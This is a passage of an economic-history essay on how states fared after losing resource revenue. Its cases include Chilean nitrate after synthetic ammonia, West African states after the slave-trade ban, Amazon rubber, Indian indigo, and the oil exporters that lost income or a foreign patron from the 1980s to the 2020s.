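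The tax, which stayed almost unchanged for half a century, also made the problem worse. At £2.50 a tonne, it took a quarter of the price when nitrate sold for £10, and would take half if the price fell to £5. A lower tax would have let Chilean producers undercut some of the new plants and might have discouraged others from being built, but the treasury would have lost money immediately, while most of the benefit would have gone to later governments.

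Carlos Ibáñez, an army officer, became president of Chile in 1927 and ruled largely as a dictator. He borrowed heavily from American banks to pay for public works and a larger state. In 1928 German producers began selling a synthetic nitrate. *From Boom to Bust* (Rodríguez-Morales, 2026) calls it a perfect substitute for the Chilean mineral and describes its arrival on the market as unexpected. Ibáñez responded by merging most of the industry into one company, half owned by the state. He gave up the export tax in return for fixed payments from the company over the following years. The company needed to sell bonds abroad to make those payments, but by then foreign lenders were buying hardly any.

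In July 1931 Chile suspended payments on its foreign debt. Students, doctors and lawyers went on strike, and Ibáñez resigned on 26 July. In September naval crews mutinied over a pay cut, and the government sent aircraft to bomb the fleet. In June 1932 a group of officers and civilians overthrew the newly elected president, Juan Esteban Montero, and proclaimed a Socialist Republic. Its first junta lasted twelve days before other officers removed it. In October voters returned a former president, Arturo Alessandri, to office. He served his full term, and elected governments ruled Chile until 1973.

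The mutiny fits the models well, since a government that runs short of money has to choose whom to stop paying. The coups of 1932 fit less easily with the argument that a permanent loss leaves little worth seizing. The plotters may not yet have believed the loss was permanent. They had seen nitrate slump and recover three times since the war, and in the models, most of the coup risk falls in the period when people still disagree about what is happening. The plotters also wanted to change economic policy, which they could do whether or not nitrate recovered.

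### How much of this was the Depression

Chile's President Ibáñez resigned during the worst part of the Great Depression. Soldiers had overthrown the governments of Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Bolivia in 1930, though none of those countries had just lost its main export to a new technology. His resignation alone is therefore weak evidence that synthetic nitrate brings down governments.

The trade figures better separate the effect of synthetic nitrogen from that of the Depression. Between 1929 and 1932, Chile's nitrate exports fell by around nine tenths, while world consumption of nitrogen fell by roughly a fifth. If Chile had kept its share of the market, its sales would also have fallen by about a fifth. Most of the loss came from buyers who switched to other sources of nitrogen, often because governments with their own synthetic plants were keeping Chilean nitrate out. Those governments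 could hardly have done this in 1910, when they had no other large source. But the Depression gave them the motive, so the two causes can't be fully separated.

Chile's copper exports also collapsed after 1929, but copper had no new competitor, and exports recovered later in the decade. Nitrate prices fell by more than 90 percent and over 200 nitrate works closed, according to figures Rodríguez-Morales takes from the historian Rory Miller, and the industry never regained its place. Peres-Cajías and colleagues show that the share of government revenue from natural resources dropped below 20 percent after the Depression and rose again in the late 1930s, by which time copper was the main source. Synthetic nitrate made the loss of nitrate income deep and permanent, and the Depression compressed it into about two years. Without the Depression, Chile might have had another decade of gradual decline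 in which to find other revenue.

The economy adjusted better than the government did, at least around the capital. Rodríguez-Morales assembled yearly industrial data for up to 24 provinces from 1909 to 1951. She compared the northern nitrate provinces, and separately Santiago and Valparaíso, with a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of other provinces that together had followed a similar path before the collapse. In Santiago and Valparaíso, industrial production, wages and assets rose to roughly three to seven times the level of the synthetic control. In the north, industry stagnated and became more concentrated in a few branches.

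She argues that this happened because the two regions had different parts of the nitrate business. Owners, managers and bankers lived in the centre and could move their money and skills into textiles or chemicals. The north had mining equipment and miners. People did not leave the north in large numbers, and some workers apparently moved into copper. Chile could also no longer afford many imports, so local factories faced less competition.

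The size of the gain in central Chile is doubtful because no other province closely matched Santiago or Valparaíso. It is easier to believe that the centre gained at all, and this matters politically because the people whose support a Chilean president most needed lived there, where the economy was growing again within a few years. A petrostate whose business families depend on import licences and government contracts would have less to move into other parts of the economy.

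### The end of the Atlantic slave trade

A ban on buying a product affects its seller much as a perfect substitute would, because demand disappears while the supply remains. For centuries some West African rulers had drawn income from selling captives to European traders. In 1807 the British Parliament banned British subjects from the trade, and the navy began to patrol the West African coast. Slave exports from that coast fell immediately, but exports from south of the equator, where Portuguese and Brazilian traders dominated, dipped briefly and then grew.

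When Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, the kingdom of Asante, in what is now Ghana, lost imports worth £200,000–400,000 a year, according to an estimate cited by Fenske and Kala (2017). No treasury accounts survive from which to calculate how much of any ruler's revenue came from the trade. Asante's rulers collected more taxes and tried to tighten their monopoly on trade. The empire of Oyo, in present-day Nigeria, taxed its outlying provinces more heavily to make up for lost revenue. The provinces rebelled, and the empire later collapsed, although its slave exports had begun to fall in the 1790s, before the ban.

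Fenske and Kala test whether wars between Africans became more common after 1807. They use a list of conflicts with at least 32 battle deaths, compiled by the political scientist Peter Brecke. They split the continent into land within 1,000 kilometres of a slave port and a comparison region between 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres away, and count the conflicts under way in each region in each year. Their basic equation is:

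conflicts = β0 + β1 (near ports × after 1807) + β2 (near ports) + β3 (after 1807) + β4 (year)

β1 is the number of extra yearly conflicts near the ports after 1807, beyond any change that both regions shared. Between the half-century before 1807 and the half-century after it, the average number of conflicts under way in a year rose from 1.04 to 3.00 near the ports and from 0.04 to 0.06 in the comparison region. The difference between the two increases, 1.94, gives a good idea of β1.

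The regressions give similar results. β1 lies between 1.96 and 2.31, depending on whether the data cover 15 or 40 years on each side of 1807, and between about 1.4 and 2.2 when each region has its own time trend. The rise came quickly and persisted, with both more new wars and longer ones. When Fenske and Kala try other years as the break, they find a significant jump only around 1807. Leaving out the Islamic regions, where there were jihads in the same period, changes the results little.

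Most of this increase came from West-Central and South-East Africa, where slave exports grew and war was one way sellers obtained more captives. The estimate there is 1.4 to 1.6 extra conflicts a year, compared with 0.55 to 0.77 in West Africa, where demand fell. Only the West African figure is relevant to what happens when rulers lose income because buyers disappear. The increase there is still notable because capturing people for sale had itself caused wars, so a fall in demand might have reduced conflict.

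Fenske and Kala rely on historians to explain the fighting, because the list of conflicts does not record what it was about. Slaves became cheaper in West Africa, and rulers used more of them as soldiers. Armies still needed imported guns and horses, which rulers paid for partly by continuing to sell captives. In Senegambia, peasants who grew peanuts for export could buy their own guns, and some supported Muslim clerics against kings who had become more oppressive as their revenue fell.

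The estimate is smaller in some checks. It drops to between 0.4 and 0.9 when the affected region consists of the modern countries that had slave ports, and for some periods it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Leaving out South Africa reduces it to between 0.7 and 1.4. The main comparison also has only two regions and one break, so anything else that changed near the coast around 1807 could account for part of the result. Fenske and Kala test several such possibilities, including better record-keeping by Europeans and colonial expansion, and none of them removes the effect.

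In the 1970s, the economic historian A. G. Hopkins proposed that the end of the slave trade caused a "crisis of adaptation" in West Africa. Selling captives required an army, so rulers and warriors controlled the business. But any household with a few trees could produce palm oil, which British factories bought for soap and lubricants. As exports shifted from captives to oil, income moved from rulers to commoners and merchants. Rulers tried to keep their position by raiding and by demanding more from traders, and Hopkins argued that the resulting disorder helped draw Britain into ruling parts of the region.

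Many historians disagree that banning the slave trade caused a crisis in West Africa's coastal trading states. Lynn (1995), in *The West African palm oil trade in the nineteenth century*, reports that few still argue for one. Austen (1997), in *A Great Debate Revisited*, also finds that most historians agreed the coast had no long-term crisis, and he calls the change "adaptation without revolution". Dalrymple-Smith (2020), in *Commercial Transitions and Abolition in West Africa 1630–1860*, argues that trade patterns from earlier centuries predict when and how each part of the coast moved from slaves to other goods, so on this account the ban mattered less than what each place could already sell.

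These historians and Fenske and Kala may both be right, because they studied different places. Ports that sold palm oil had a new income, but kingdoms several hundred kilometres inland often did not. Near the ports, the estimated increase was about 0.3 conflicts a year on land that suited oil crops and 1.7 to 2.0 on the rest. These are simple counts, so the unsuitable land may have had more conflicts partly because there was more of it. The protective effect of palm oil was also weaker in West Africa than elsewhere.

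Dahomey, a kingdom in what is now Benin, found it difficult to give up the slave trade even though it had palm oil. Its king, Gezo, who reigned from 1818 to 1858, had overthrown his brother with money from a Brazilian slave trader and justified the coup by presenting himself as the better warrior. When a British envoy asked him in 1848 to give up the slave trade, he answered that this would cause "such a revolution as would deprive him of his throne" (Law 1997, *The Politics of Commercial Transition*).

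Brazil closed its market to slave imports soon after 1850, and a British naval blockade forced Gezo to sign a treaty against slave exports in January 1852. He then stopped large military campaigns, set up royal palm plantations and taxed the oil harvest. Farming was beneath a warrior king, so the court created a fictitious second king "of the bush", in whose name the royal oil business could operate. Gezo also reduced human sacrifice, whose victims had mostly been prisoners of war.

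The reforms lasted about five years. Cuban demand for slaves recovered, the price of palm oil slipped after 1854, and a faction of senior chiefs turned against King Gezo. He began encouraging slave exports again in 1857, and his army resumed raiding in 1858. He died that year, and his heir, who had associated with the opposition, took the throne after a disputed succession. The dynasty ruled until France conquered the kingdom in the 1890s.

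Law argues that the state never controlled the palm oil trade as closely as it had controlled the slave trade, and so never earned as much from it. But he considers Dahomey's identity as a military power more important. War brought the chiefs rank and religious standing as well as captives to sell, and palm oil could replace only the money. The officers of a modern petrostate might likewise resent a reform that balances the budget but leaves them with less to command. Gezo could also return to selling slaves because one large buyer remained, an option that a government would not have if nobody wanted its product.

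### Rubber and indigo

Until about 1900, nearly all good natural rubber came from wild trees, most of them in the Amazon basin. Brazil's 1891 constitution gave its states the power to tax exports, and the rubber states of Pará and Amazonas came to depend on these taxes for most of their revenue. They built opera houses, tramways and ports, and borrowed in Europe against future taxes.

The rival industry had begun in 1876, when the English planter Henry Wickham carried some 70,000 rubber seeds to London. Seedlings went on to Ceylon and Malaya. Botanists needed about twenty years to work out how to tap cultivated trees without killing them, and planters then had to wait five to seven years for new trees to mature. Plantations supplied only about a tenth of the world's rubber in 1910, when the price peaked. By 1913 the price had fallen to about a third of that peak. Plantations overtook wild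 rubber in 1913 or 1914 and supplied around nine tenths of the world's rubber by the early 1920s. Growers in the Amazon could not copy the plantations because a native leaf disease destroys rubber trees planted close together.

Pará and Amazonas fell behind on salaries and debts. The federal government launched a rescue plan for rubber in 1912 and dropped it within about two years. Local politics was violent, as it had been during the boom. The revolt most clearly connected with the loss of income came much later, in July 1924, when junior officers in Manaus, the capital of Amazonas, deposed the governor and held the city for about a month before federal troops restored control. Unpaid public salaries were among the grievances, although the officers also belonged to a national movement against the federal government.

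The collapse of a state government in the Amazon could not bring down Brazil, because the federal government in Rio de Janeiro still had coffee revenue and an army. Many people also left the region, which limited the number who expected to be paid. An independent country in the same position would have needed a foreign patron to send money and troops.

Synthetic indigo destroyed an industry just as thoroughly but caused no fiscal crisis. The German chemist Adolf von Baeyer first made the blue dye around 1880, but his methods were too expensive to compete. After years of looking for a cheaper method, BASF began selling synthetic indigo in 1897. World production of plant indigo fell from about 19,000 tonnes that year to about 1,000 in 1914. Most of the plant indigo had come from British India, but the government there drew its income mainly from land revenue, salt, opium and customs duties,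 so the loss barely affected its finances.

Indigo planters passed part of their loss on to their tenants. In the district of Champaran, in Bihar, tenant farmers had to grow indigo on a fixed part of their land. As the crop lost its value, planters demanded higher rents or lump sums to release them from the obligation. The First World War cut off German synthetic dyes and revived the crop for a few years, much as it had revived nitrate. In 1917 Mohandas Gandhi led a campaign on the tenants' behalf, his first large one in India, and the government abolished the compulsory planting the next year. Synthetic dyes did cause political conflict, but it was over who should bear a private loss, and the government could mediate because its own income was safe.

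### How long it took

The dates below depend on judgement. The start of Chile's crisis, for example, could be dated to the slump of 1919, only six years after the first ammonia plant opened.

| Case | Discovery or decision | First commercial use or effective ban | Crisis | Years from discovery to crisis | Years from first use to crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 1909 | 1913 | 1931 | 22 | 18 |
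| Amazon rubber | 1876 | about 1900 | about 1913 | 37 | 13 |
| Indian indigo (planters only) | about 1880 | 1897 | about 1905 | 25 | 8 |
| Slave exports, Asante | 1807 | 1808 | within a few years | a few | a few |
| Slave exports, Dahomey | 1807 | 1851 | 1852 | 45 | 1 |

How quickly a ban takes effect depends on how quickly it is enforced. Britain's ban on the slave trade hurt Asante almost immediately, while Dahomey had more than forty years of warning because Brazilian ships kept coming to buy enslaved people. With the new technologies, much of the delay came before the first sale. Baeyer's synthetic indigo needed some seventeen years of further chemistry before it could compete on price, and plantation rubber needed two decades of experiments with tapping. AI could plausibly shorten this kind of research a great deal.

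After the first sale, the pace of change depended more on physical constraints. Rubber trees could not be made to grow faster. Ammonia plants needed steel vessels that could withstand very high pressure, and Germany built the plants as quickly as it did because it was at war. Demand for fertiliser grew enough for both Chile and its competitors to sell, and better refining in the Atacama kept Chilean nitrate competitive for longer. Even if a finished design for an ammonia plant had existed from the start, Chile would probably have had several years before its revenue collapsed.

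Rulers did not benefit from all those years of warning. By 1929, Chile had known about synthetic ammonia for sixteen years, but its income was still about as high as in 1917 and its government was borrowing against it. The fiscal crisis then unfolded in about two years. Oil exporters could have a similar experience if total energy demand keeps growing while oil's share of it falls, because their sales would hold up until demand stopped growing.

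Historians remember Chilean nitrate and Amazon rubber because they ended badly, so these cases are also a biased sample. Some countries moved away from a resource without much trouble. Peres-Cajías and colleagues report that fish, timber and minerals made up about 80 percent of Norway's exports in 1870 and less than 30 percent in 1938. No fiscal crisis followed, because these industries had never supplied much more than a tenth of government revenue. Since Norway did not depend on a single source of income, its experience shows how to avoid such dependence but not how a dependent state can survive losing its income.

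The cases in this section also leave out substitutes that failed, which makes a new substitute look more certain to succeed than it is. Before Haber, other chemists had found two ways of taking nitrogen from the air, and factories were using both by about 1905, but Chile's nitrate exports kept growing. In 1913, an official in Santiago could have cited both methods as a reason to ignore the news from Germany.

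The bias also affects the lags, because a slow decline that a treasury absorbs over fifty years does not count as a crisis and is left out of the table. The nitrate and Dahomey crises have clear dates partly because of other events, the Depression in the first case and the arrival of the British navy in the second. New technology alone might well have taken longer to cause a crisis. This is only mildly reassuring for a present-day exporter, because another shock, such as a war or a banking crisis, is quite likely during a decade or two of decline.

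## Past cases of falling oil prices and lost foreign patrons

Few governments have lost their income to a new technology, but many have lived through a deep fall in the price of oil, and some have lost a foreign patron that kept them solvent. The longest oil slump began in the 1980s. Oil had reached about $37 a barrel in 1980, after the Iranian revolution, but new fields outside OPEC, energy saving and a recession then produced a glut. Saudi Arabia supported the price for several years by pumping less, but abandoned this policy in the autumn of 1985. The price collapsed within months and mostly stayed below $20 until Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990.

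Adjusted for inflation, oil did not regain its 1980 price for more than twenty years, so for most rulers of the time the loss was in effect permanent. But they did not know it would last that long, and buyers still wanted their oil. A country that could pump more could recover part of the lost revenue.

### The 1980s glut in 29 countries

Vlaskamp (2025), in *Pathways to instability*, examines why the glut destabilized some exporters and not others. He reviews the histories of 29 countries, nearly all of which earned at least 10 percent of GDP or 20 percent of their export income from oil in 1980–85, and judges that falling oil prices made eleven of them less stable. He then uses qualitative comparative analysis, which describes each country by a set of yes-or-no answers and looks for combinations shared by countries with the same outcome. This method can find several combinations that lead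 to the same outcome, but it cannot estimate how much any single factor raises the risk.

Vlaskamp puts four questions to each country:

- Did it have little oil income per head but depend heavily on it? Yes if oil brought in less than about $2,000 a person and oil exports exceeded 10 percent of GDP (18 countries).
- Did its politics run on patronage? Yes if experts scored it above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 (5 countries).
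- Did the state provide broad public services? Yes if experts scored it above 1 on a scale from 0 to 4 (7 countries).
- Was it politically free? Yes if Freedom House, an American organisation that rates civil liberties, called it "free" (5 countries).

Sorting the countries by his answers gives the following result.

| Conditions | Destabilised | Not destabilised by oil |
|---|---|---|
| Low income per head, high dependence, heavy patronage | Cameroon, Republic of the Congo, Mexico, Nigeria | none |
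| Low income per head, high dependence, broad public services | Algeria, Soviet Union, Tunisia | Iran |
| Low income per head, high dependence, political freedom | Ecuador, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela | none |
| Low income per head, high dependence, none of the three | Gabon | Angola, Bahrain, Egypt, Indonesia, Iraq, Malaysia |
| All other countries | none | Albania, China, Kuwait, Libya, Norway, Oman, Peru, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, United Arab Emirates |

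The African patronage states had borrowed against future oil income during the boom. After 1986 they needed loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which demanded cuts. The governments dismissed ordinary public workers and spared the people at the top. Protests led to elections in the early 1990s, but the old rulers mostly kept or regained power. Paul Biya, Cameroon's president during the crash, was still in office in 2025.

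Governments that provided broad services put off cutting them, then faced riots when they made the cuts. Tunisia raised the price of bread and had an uprising in 1984. Three years later the prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, declared the president, Habib Bourguiba, unfit to govern and took his place. Bourguiba was in his eighties, which fits Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's argument that old autocrats have trouble promising future rewards. In the free countries, unions, business groups and officers could organise against austerity. In 1987, members of Ecuador's air force kidnapped the president and held him for eleven hours to win an amnesty for a rebel general.

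The evidence supports the three routes less clearly than it may appear. Vlaskamp set the cut-off for patronage partly by looking at outcomes. The scores had a gap around 0.75, and four of the five countries above it had become unstable. Users of the method accept this practice, but it means that some of the fit between the routes and the outcomes comes from the choice of cut-off. He also counted a country as destabilised only if he found that oil prices had played a part, so China's protests of 1989 and Peru's civil war do not count. The study can compare exporters hurt by the glut with those it spared, but it cannot show that cheap oil causes instability, because its definition of instability already assumes the link.

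Deciding whether oil played a part is also hard. Vlaskamp calls Nigeria's 1983 coup unrelated to oil at one point, but elsewhere blames it on corruption that grew worse as officials fought over shrinking oil money. He also classifies Algeria inconsistently. In his final results, it is a dependent country with low oil income per head that lost its stability. In the list of combinations from which he derives those results, it is grouped with China and the United Arab Emirates among the stable countries that did not meet the first condition, while Iran is among the unstable ones. He may have swapped Algeria and Iran by mistake, since his account of each country's history matches the final results.

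Gabon fits none of the routes. It had protests and several coup attempts, but the experts' patronage score was too low for the first route. Vlaskamp thinks the score is wrong, since scholars usually describe Gabon as a state run on patronage. He may be right, but he did not re-examine the scores for the countries that did fit a route.

The political conditions also explain less than they seem to. Heavy patronage and broad public services are close to opposites, so a wide range of governments meets one condition or the other. The cut-off for "broad" services is low enough to include states that spent most of their social budget on favoured groups. The combination of low oil income per head and high dependence explains most of the difference in stability. Of the 18 countries with that combination, 11 became unstable, while none of the 11 other countries did. Basedau and Lay found much the same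 for civil war.

The size of a country's revenue loss had surprisingly little effect on its stability. Saudi Arabia's oil revenue fell from $102 billion in 1980 to $28.5 billion in 1986, and Libya's fell from $21 billion in 1981 to $5.4 billion in 1986. Both countries stayed stable despite losing nearly three quarters of their oil revenue. Saudi Arabia postponed building projects but largely spared its citizens. Kuwait drew on its foreign investments, pumped more oil and aimed its cuts at foreign residents.

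Some poorer exporters also coped. Egypt's petroleum sales fell by half, but it received American aid for keeping peace with Israel, and in 1991 the United States and its allies forgave half its debt. Indonesia's president, Suharto, began to raise taxes and cut subsidies in the early 1980s, before the worst of the fall. In Iran, tax income rose by 95 percent between 1976 and 1985 while oil income fell by 42 percent. The revolutionary government did this during a war with Iraq, after crushing its rivals and with the help of the bazaar merchants. A state can evidently replace a good deal of lost oil income with taxes within ten years, though Iran still had oil to sell.

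### Algeria and Venezuela

Algeria had little financial protection when the oil price fell. *The Impact of Low Oil Prices on Algeria* (Escribano, 2016) reports that the country's reserves always covered less than two and a half months of imports between 1984 and 1989, and that payments on foreign debt took 60 to 80 percent of its export earnings. The economy shrank for three years in a row from 1986. The ruling National Liberation Front, which had built its support on public jobs and free services, cut both.

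Student protests in the city of Constantine set off riots across eastern Algeria in November 1986. In October 1988, much larger riots spread from Algiers to other cities. Officials counted 159 dead and 7,000 arrests, according to *Chadli's Perestroika* (1990), published by MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. MERIP's *Algeria's Food Security Crisis* (1990) puts the dead in the hundreds. President Chadli Bendjedid responded to the riots by allowing other parties to compete.

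The Islamic Salvation Front, an Islamist party, won the 1990 local elections and then more than 80 percent of the seats decided in the first round of the December 1991 parliamentary election. On 11 January 1992 the army forced Bendjedid to resign and cancelled the second round. The civil war that followed lasted about ten years and killed more than 150,000 people by Escribano's estimate. The riots came two years after the price collapse, and lost revenue explains them fairly well. The coup came six years after the collapse, and the war also required a free election and an army that refused to accept the result.

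Algeria's generals kept power throughout, helped by oil and gas. Crisis Group's *Algeria's Economy* describes fields deep in the Sahara, far from the fighting, where foreign companies kept investing. Southern European governments were reluctant to press the generals because their countries were buying more Algerian gas every year. The generals took commissions on imports and used the money for patronage. A smaller income was enough to keep the ruling coalition together once the government stopped trying to satisfy everyone else.

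Venezuela was South America's most stable democracy in the early 1980s. Its governments borrowed through the first years of the oil glut because unions and wealthy families both opposed reform. In early 1989 a new president, Carlos Andrés Pérez, announced an austerity programme, and riots in Caracas left hundreds dead, perhaps thousands. Officers attempted two coups in 1992, one led by Lieutenant Colonel Hugo Chávez, and both failed. Congress removed Pérez in 1993. Chávez won the presidency in 1998 and replaced the constitution in 1999, thirteen years after oil prices collapsed.

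Nearby Trinidad and Tobago had a similar slump, and voters gave the opposition 33 of the 36 seats in parliament in 1986. A small Islamist group took the prime minister hostage in 1990, but democracy survived. Vlaskamp suggests that Trinidad's elites never gave up on the political system, whereas some of Venezuela's politicians and officers did. This is plausible but hard to test, because the best evidence that elites have given up on a system is usually their attempt to overthrow it.

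### The Soviet Union

The economist Yegor Gaidar, in *The Soviet Collapse*, explains the end of the Soviet Union in terms of grain and oil. He was acting prime minister of Russia in 1992, so he had seen the accounts and had a record to defend. From the 1960s to the late 1980s, he writes, the state collected about 65 million tonnes of grain a year while the cities gained 80 million people. The government covered the shortfall with imported grain and, because foreigners did not want Soviet machinery, paid for it with oil, mostly from new fields in Western Siberia.

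Gaidar dates the Soviet collapse from 13 September 1985, when the Saudi oil minister announced that his country would stop protecting the oil price. By Gaidar's figures, the Soviet Union then lost about $20 billion a year. Its leaders could have charged their East European allies hard currency for oil, imported less food or cut the arms industry. They feared losing the allies, the support of the cities or the support of regional and industrial bosses, so they borrowed instead.

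In 1989 the government sought a loan from 300 banks, and only five were willing. After that it could borrow only from Western governments, which would not lend to a country that was sending troops against Poles or Lithuanians. Gaidar argues that this is why Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, let Eastern Europe go and did not use enough force to keep the Baltic republics. Hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991 but gave up within three days. In November the foreign trade bank reported that it had no money left, and the country dissolved in December, a little over six years after the Saudi announcement.

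The historian Chris Miller gives oil a smaller role. In the Moscow Times article *Russia Blames Oil Prices, Ignores Real Problems*, he points out that Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol cost the budget 15 billion roubles in its first year, about as much as cheaper oil did. Food subsidies had reached 15 percent of GDP by 1990. *Gorbachev vs. Deng*, Guriev's review of Miller's book on the Soviet economy, reports that the budget deficit grew from 2 percent of GDP in 1985 to 10 percent in 1990 and over 30 percent in 1991, though scholars dispute these figures. Miller mainly blames the farm, arms and energy lobbies, which Gorbachev was unwilling to confront.

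Gaidar and Miller are partly measuring different things. The alcohol tax brought in roubles, which the government could replace by printing more, though this caused inflation and empty shops. Oil brought in dollars, which the government needed to buy grain and could not print. The fall in oil prices may therefore have added only modestly to the budget deficit and still have determined when the country ran out of foreign currency.

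Other scholars doubt that economics explains the break-up at all. Barnes (2011), in *Do We Have a Winner?*, finds that oil has only a small role in most scholarly accounts. Gorbachev wanted reform long before the price fell, and many governments have survived worse economic crises, including the Soviet government during the Second World War. Beissinger (2023) makes a similar point in *Collapse from Inside-Out or Outside-In?*, a review of the historian Vladislav Zubok's book on the collapse. Most of 69 countries studied since 1900 had a debt crisis or runaway inflation at some time, but fewer than 7 percent of these episodes led to a coup attempt or mass revolt.

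Zubok's explanation is economic, but he blames the damage on Gorbachev's failed reforms, according to Whisenhunt (2022) in *Book Review*. Beissinger puts more weight on glasnost, Gorbachev's policy of open debate, which allowed nationalist movements to grow until most republics wanted sovereignty. Neither cheap oil nor bad reforms easily explains why the country split exactly along the borders of its fifteen republics. Lost oil income probably made it more expensive to hold the republics by force, because Gorbachev would have lost his last lenders if he had tried.

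### Cuba, North Korea, Iraq and Venezuela after 2014

The Soviet Union was itself a patron of Cuba. It bought Cuban sugar far above the world price and supplied cheap oil, some of which Cuba resold abroad. By common estimates, this support was worth $4 billion or more a year, perhaps a fifth of the Cuban economy. The support ended between 1990 and 1992. By 1993 Cuba's imports had fallen by about three quarters and its economy had shrunk by roughly a third. People lost weight, and power cuts lasted much of the day.

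Fidel Castro's government rationed scarce goods, made it legal to hold dollars, reopened farmers' markets and invited foreign companies to build hotels. The armed forces, under his brother Raúl, went into tourism and trade, which gave officers a new income. Castro had already removed one possible challenger in 1989, when a court sentenced General Arnaldo Ochoa to death for drug trafficking. Army officers had also taken over the interior ministry. The only large riot broke out in Havana in August 1994. Castro responded by letting people leave, and about 35,000 left on rafts within weeks.

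North Korea's losses were greater, but it changed less. In 1991 Moscow began to demand payment in hard currency at world prices, and within a few years trade between the two countries had fallen by around 90 percent. Without cheap oil, North Korea could not make enough fertiliser or run its irrigation pumps, and floods in 1995 ruined the harvest. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from a few hundred thousand to more than two million, in a population of about 22 million. By South Korean estimates, the economy shrank by around 30 percent between 1990 and 1998.

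The founder, Kim Il Sung, died in July 1994, so the worst years coincided with a succession, a combination that selectorate theory treats as particularly dangerous. His son Kim Jong Il stayed in power. He had been the designated heir for about two decades, which gave officers time to learn who would keep their positions. He gave the army priority for food and official posts. Foreign aid, including food from the United States and South Korea, eased the shortage, and China kept supplying fuel because it did not want a collapse on its border. The state also stopped enforcing many of its rules against private trade, so hungry people could look for food in markets instead of demanding it from officials.

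Iraq's loss was the most sudden. The United Nations banned its oil exports in August 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and export income fell by more than 90%. Apart from sales to Jordan and smuggling, exports did not resume until December 1996, when the oil-for-food programme allowed supervised sales. In March 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, rebels seized most of the country's provinces. The Republican Guard, Saddam Hussein's best-paid troops, retook the south within weeks, but Saddam lost control of much of the Kurdish north.

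Saddam kept paying the Guard and his own relatives, and gave loyal tribes and officials a share of the smuggling profits. He paid everyone else with newly printed money, and their salaries became nearly worthless. From September 1990 the government also gave every registered household a monthly food ration. It prevented mass starvation and made families dependent on staying on the government's list. Several groups of officers plotted against him in the 1990s and failed, and he ruled until the American-led invasion of 2003.

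Venezuela's second crisis was much deeper than its first. Chávez had dismissed most of the national oil company's staff after strikes, and production was already in trouble when the price fell in 2014. *Traumatic Decarbonization in Fragile States* (Sarkar, Spatz and colleagues, 2024) reports that output then dropped from well over 2 million barrels a day to about 500,000 in 2020. American sanctions deepened the crisis, and the economy shrank by roughly three quarters. More than seven million people left, about a quarter of the population. Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, put down protests and gave the military a larger share of business, especially mining. Officials and officers made money from illegal gold and drug trafficking. Maduro stayed in office until American forces seized him in January 2026, and his vice-president took over a largely unchanged government.

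### South Sudan and Sudan

Sarkar and colleagues call a fast, unplanned loss of oil and gas revenue "traumatic decarbonization." They focus on states where politics works as a market, in which a ruler buys the loyalty of commanders and party bosses, who compare offers and can sell their support elsewhere. The price of loyalty rises quickly when money is plentiful but falls slowly, if at all, when money is short. A ruler whose income falls by half therefore still has to pay most of what loyalty cost before.

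South Sudan was an extreme case. A 2005 peace agreement gave the southern rebel movement a share of Sudan's oil revenue, and from 2006 the movement used the money to put rival armed groups on the government payroll. The arrangement encouraged blackmail. A commander who wanted a larger share would mutiny, fight for a while and settle for a better post, and others would then reconsider their own deals.

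South Sudan became independent in 2011, with oil supplying over 95 percent of its budget. In January 2012 its leaders shut down all production to avoid sharing revenue with Sudan, which owned the export pipeline. They expected the stoppage to be brief. Production resumed in 2013, but income did not fully recover, and civil war broke out that December after the president and his former deputy fell out. Sarkar and colleagues treat the lost revenue as one of several causes of the war.

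When the government could no longer pay commanders, it let them collect their own income. Armed groups taxed and looted the people in their areas, diverted food aid and seized land, and some villagers ended up as labourers on what had been their family farms. Such predation can keep fighters supplied for years without oil money. But a ruler has less control over loot, which goes first to whoever holds the territory, than over oil money, which arrives in one place for the ruler to hand out. The 2015 peace agreement failed partly because there was no money to rebuild the old payroll.

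Sudan lost three quarters of its oil production when the south seceded in 2011. Among recent losses by oil exporters, this comes closest to being fast, permanent and expected, since a 2005 agreement had promised the south a vote on independence. President Omar al-Bashir turned to gold and to hiring out soldiers for wars in Yemen and Libya. Small-scale miners dug the gold in remote areas, and Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, a paramilitary commander known as Hemedti, gained control of much of it. Hemedti also dealt directly with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, so he no longer needed Bashir's money. Bashir cut food subsidies, protests spread, and the generals removed him in April 2019. Hemedti and the army overthrew the civilian-led transitional government in 2021 and went to war with each other in 2023.

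Sarkar and colleagues examine six countries, including Ecuador, Iraq, Nigeria and Venezuela. None became more democratic or built a productive economy after losing oil income. Ecuador avoided the worst outcomes because its courts and ministries still constrained its politicians. These results count against the prediction that rulers liberalise when free resources run out, although five of the six countries already had weak institutions.

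Their data on peace agreements support the same conclusion. Between 1990 and 2020, short ceasefires became more common in oil countries when oil was cheap, and broad settlements became more common when it was expensive. Countries without oil had no such pattern. This fits the idea that rulers need money to make peace as well as war, but the comparison uses yearly counts, so other changes over those thirty years could explain part of the pattern.

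### What separated the breakdowns from the survivors

These well-known cases are a biased sample, like the nitrate and rubber cases, but they let us compare how quickly the breaks came and what the survivors had in common.

| Case | Loss began | What happened from within | Years after the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1985 | Country dissolved | 6 |
| Algeria | 1986 | Army removed the president, civil war | 6 |
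| Venezuela, first crisis | 1986 | Two failed coups, president removed | 6–7 |
| Sudan | 2011 | Generals removed the president | 8 |
| South Sudan | 2012 | Civil war, president stayed | 2 |
| Cuba | 1990 | Government survived | – |
| Iraq | 1990 | Government survived until a foreign invasion | – |
| North Korea | 1991 | Government survived, including a succession | – |
| Venezuela, second crisis | 2014 | Government survived until foreign forces seized the president | – |

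Kuwait and Saudi Arabia survived because their rent per head was so high that they could lose most of their income and still pay their citizens. Cuba and North Korea had very little money per head, but they survived by letting most people become desperately poor while protecting the few whose support they needed. The governments that broke down often had too little money to keep paying everyone and were unwilling, or unable, to impose the loss by force. Algeria and the Soviet Union also opened up their politics while they were running out of money, whereas Cuba, North Korea and Iraq did not.

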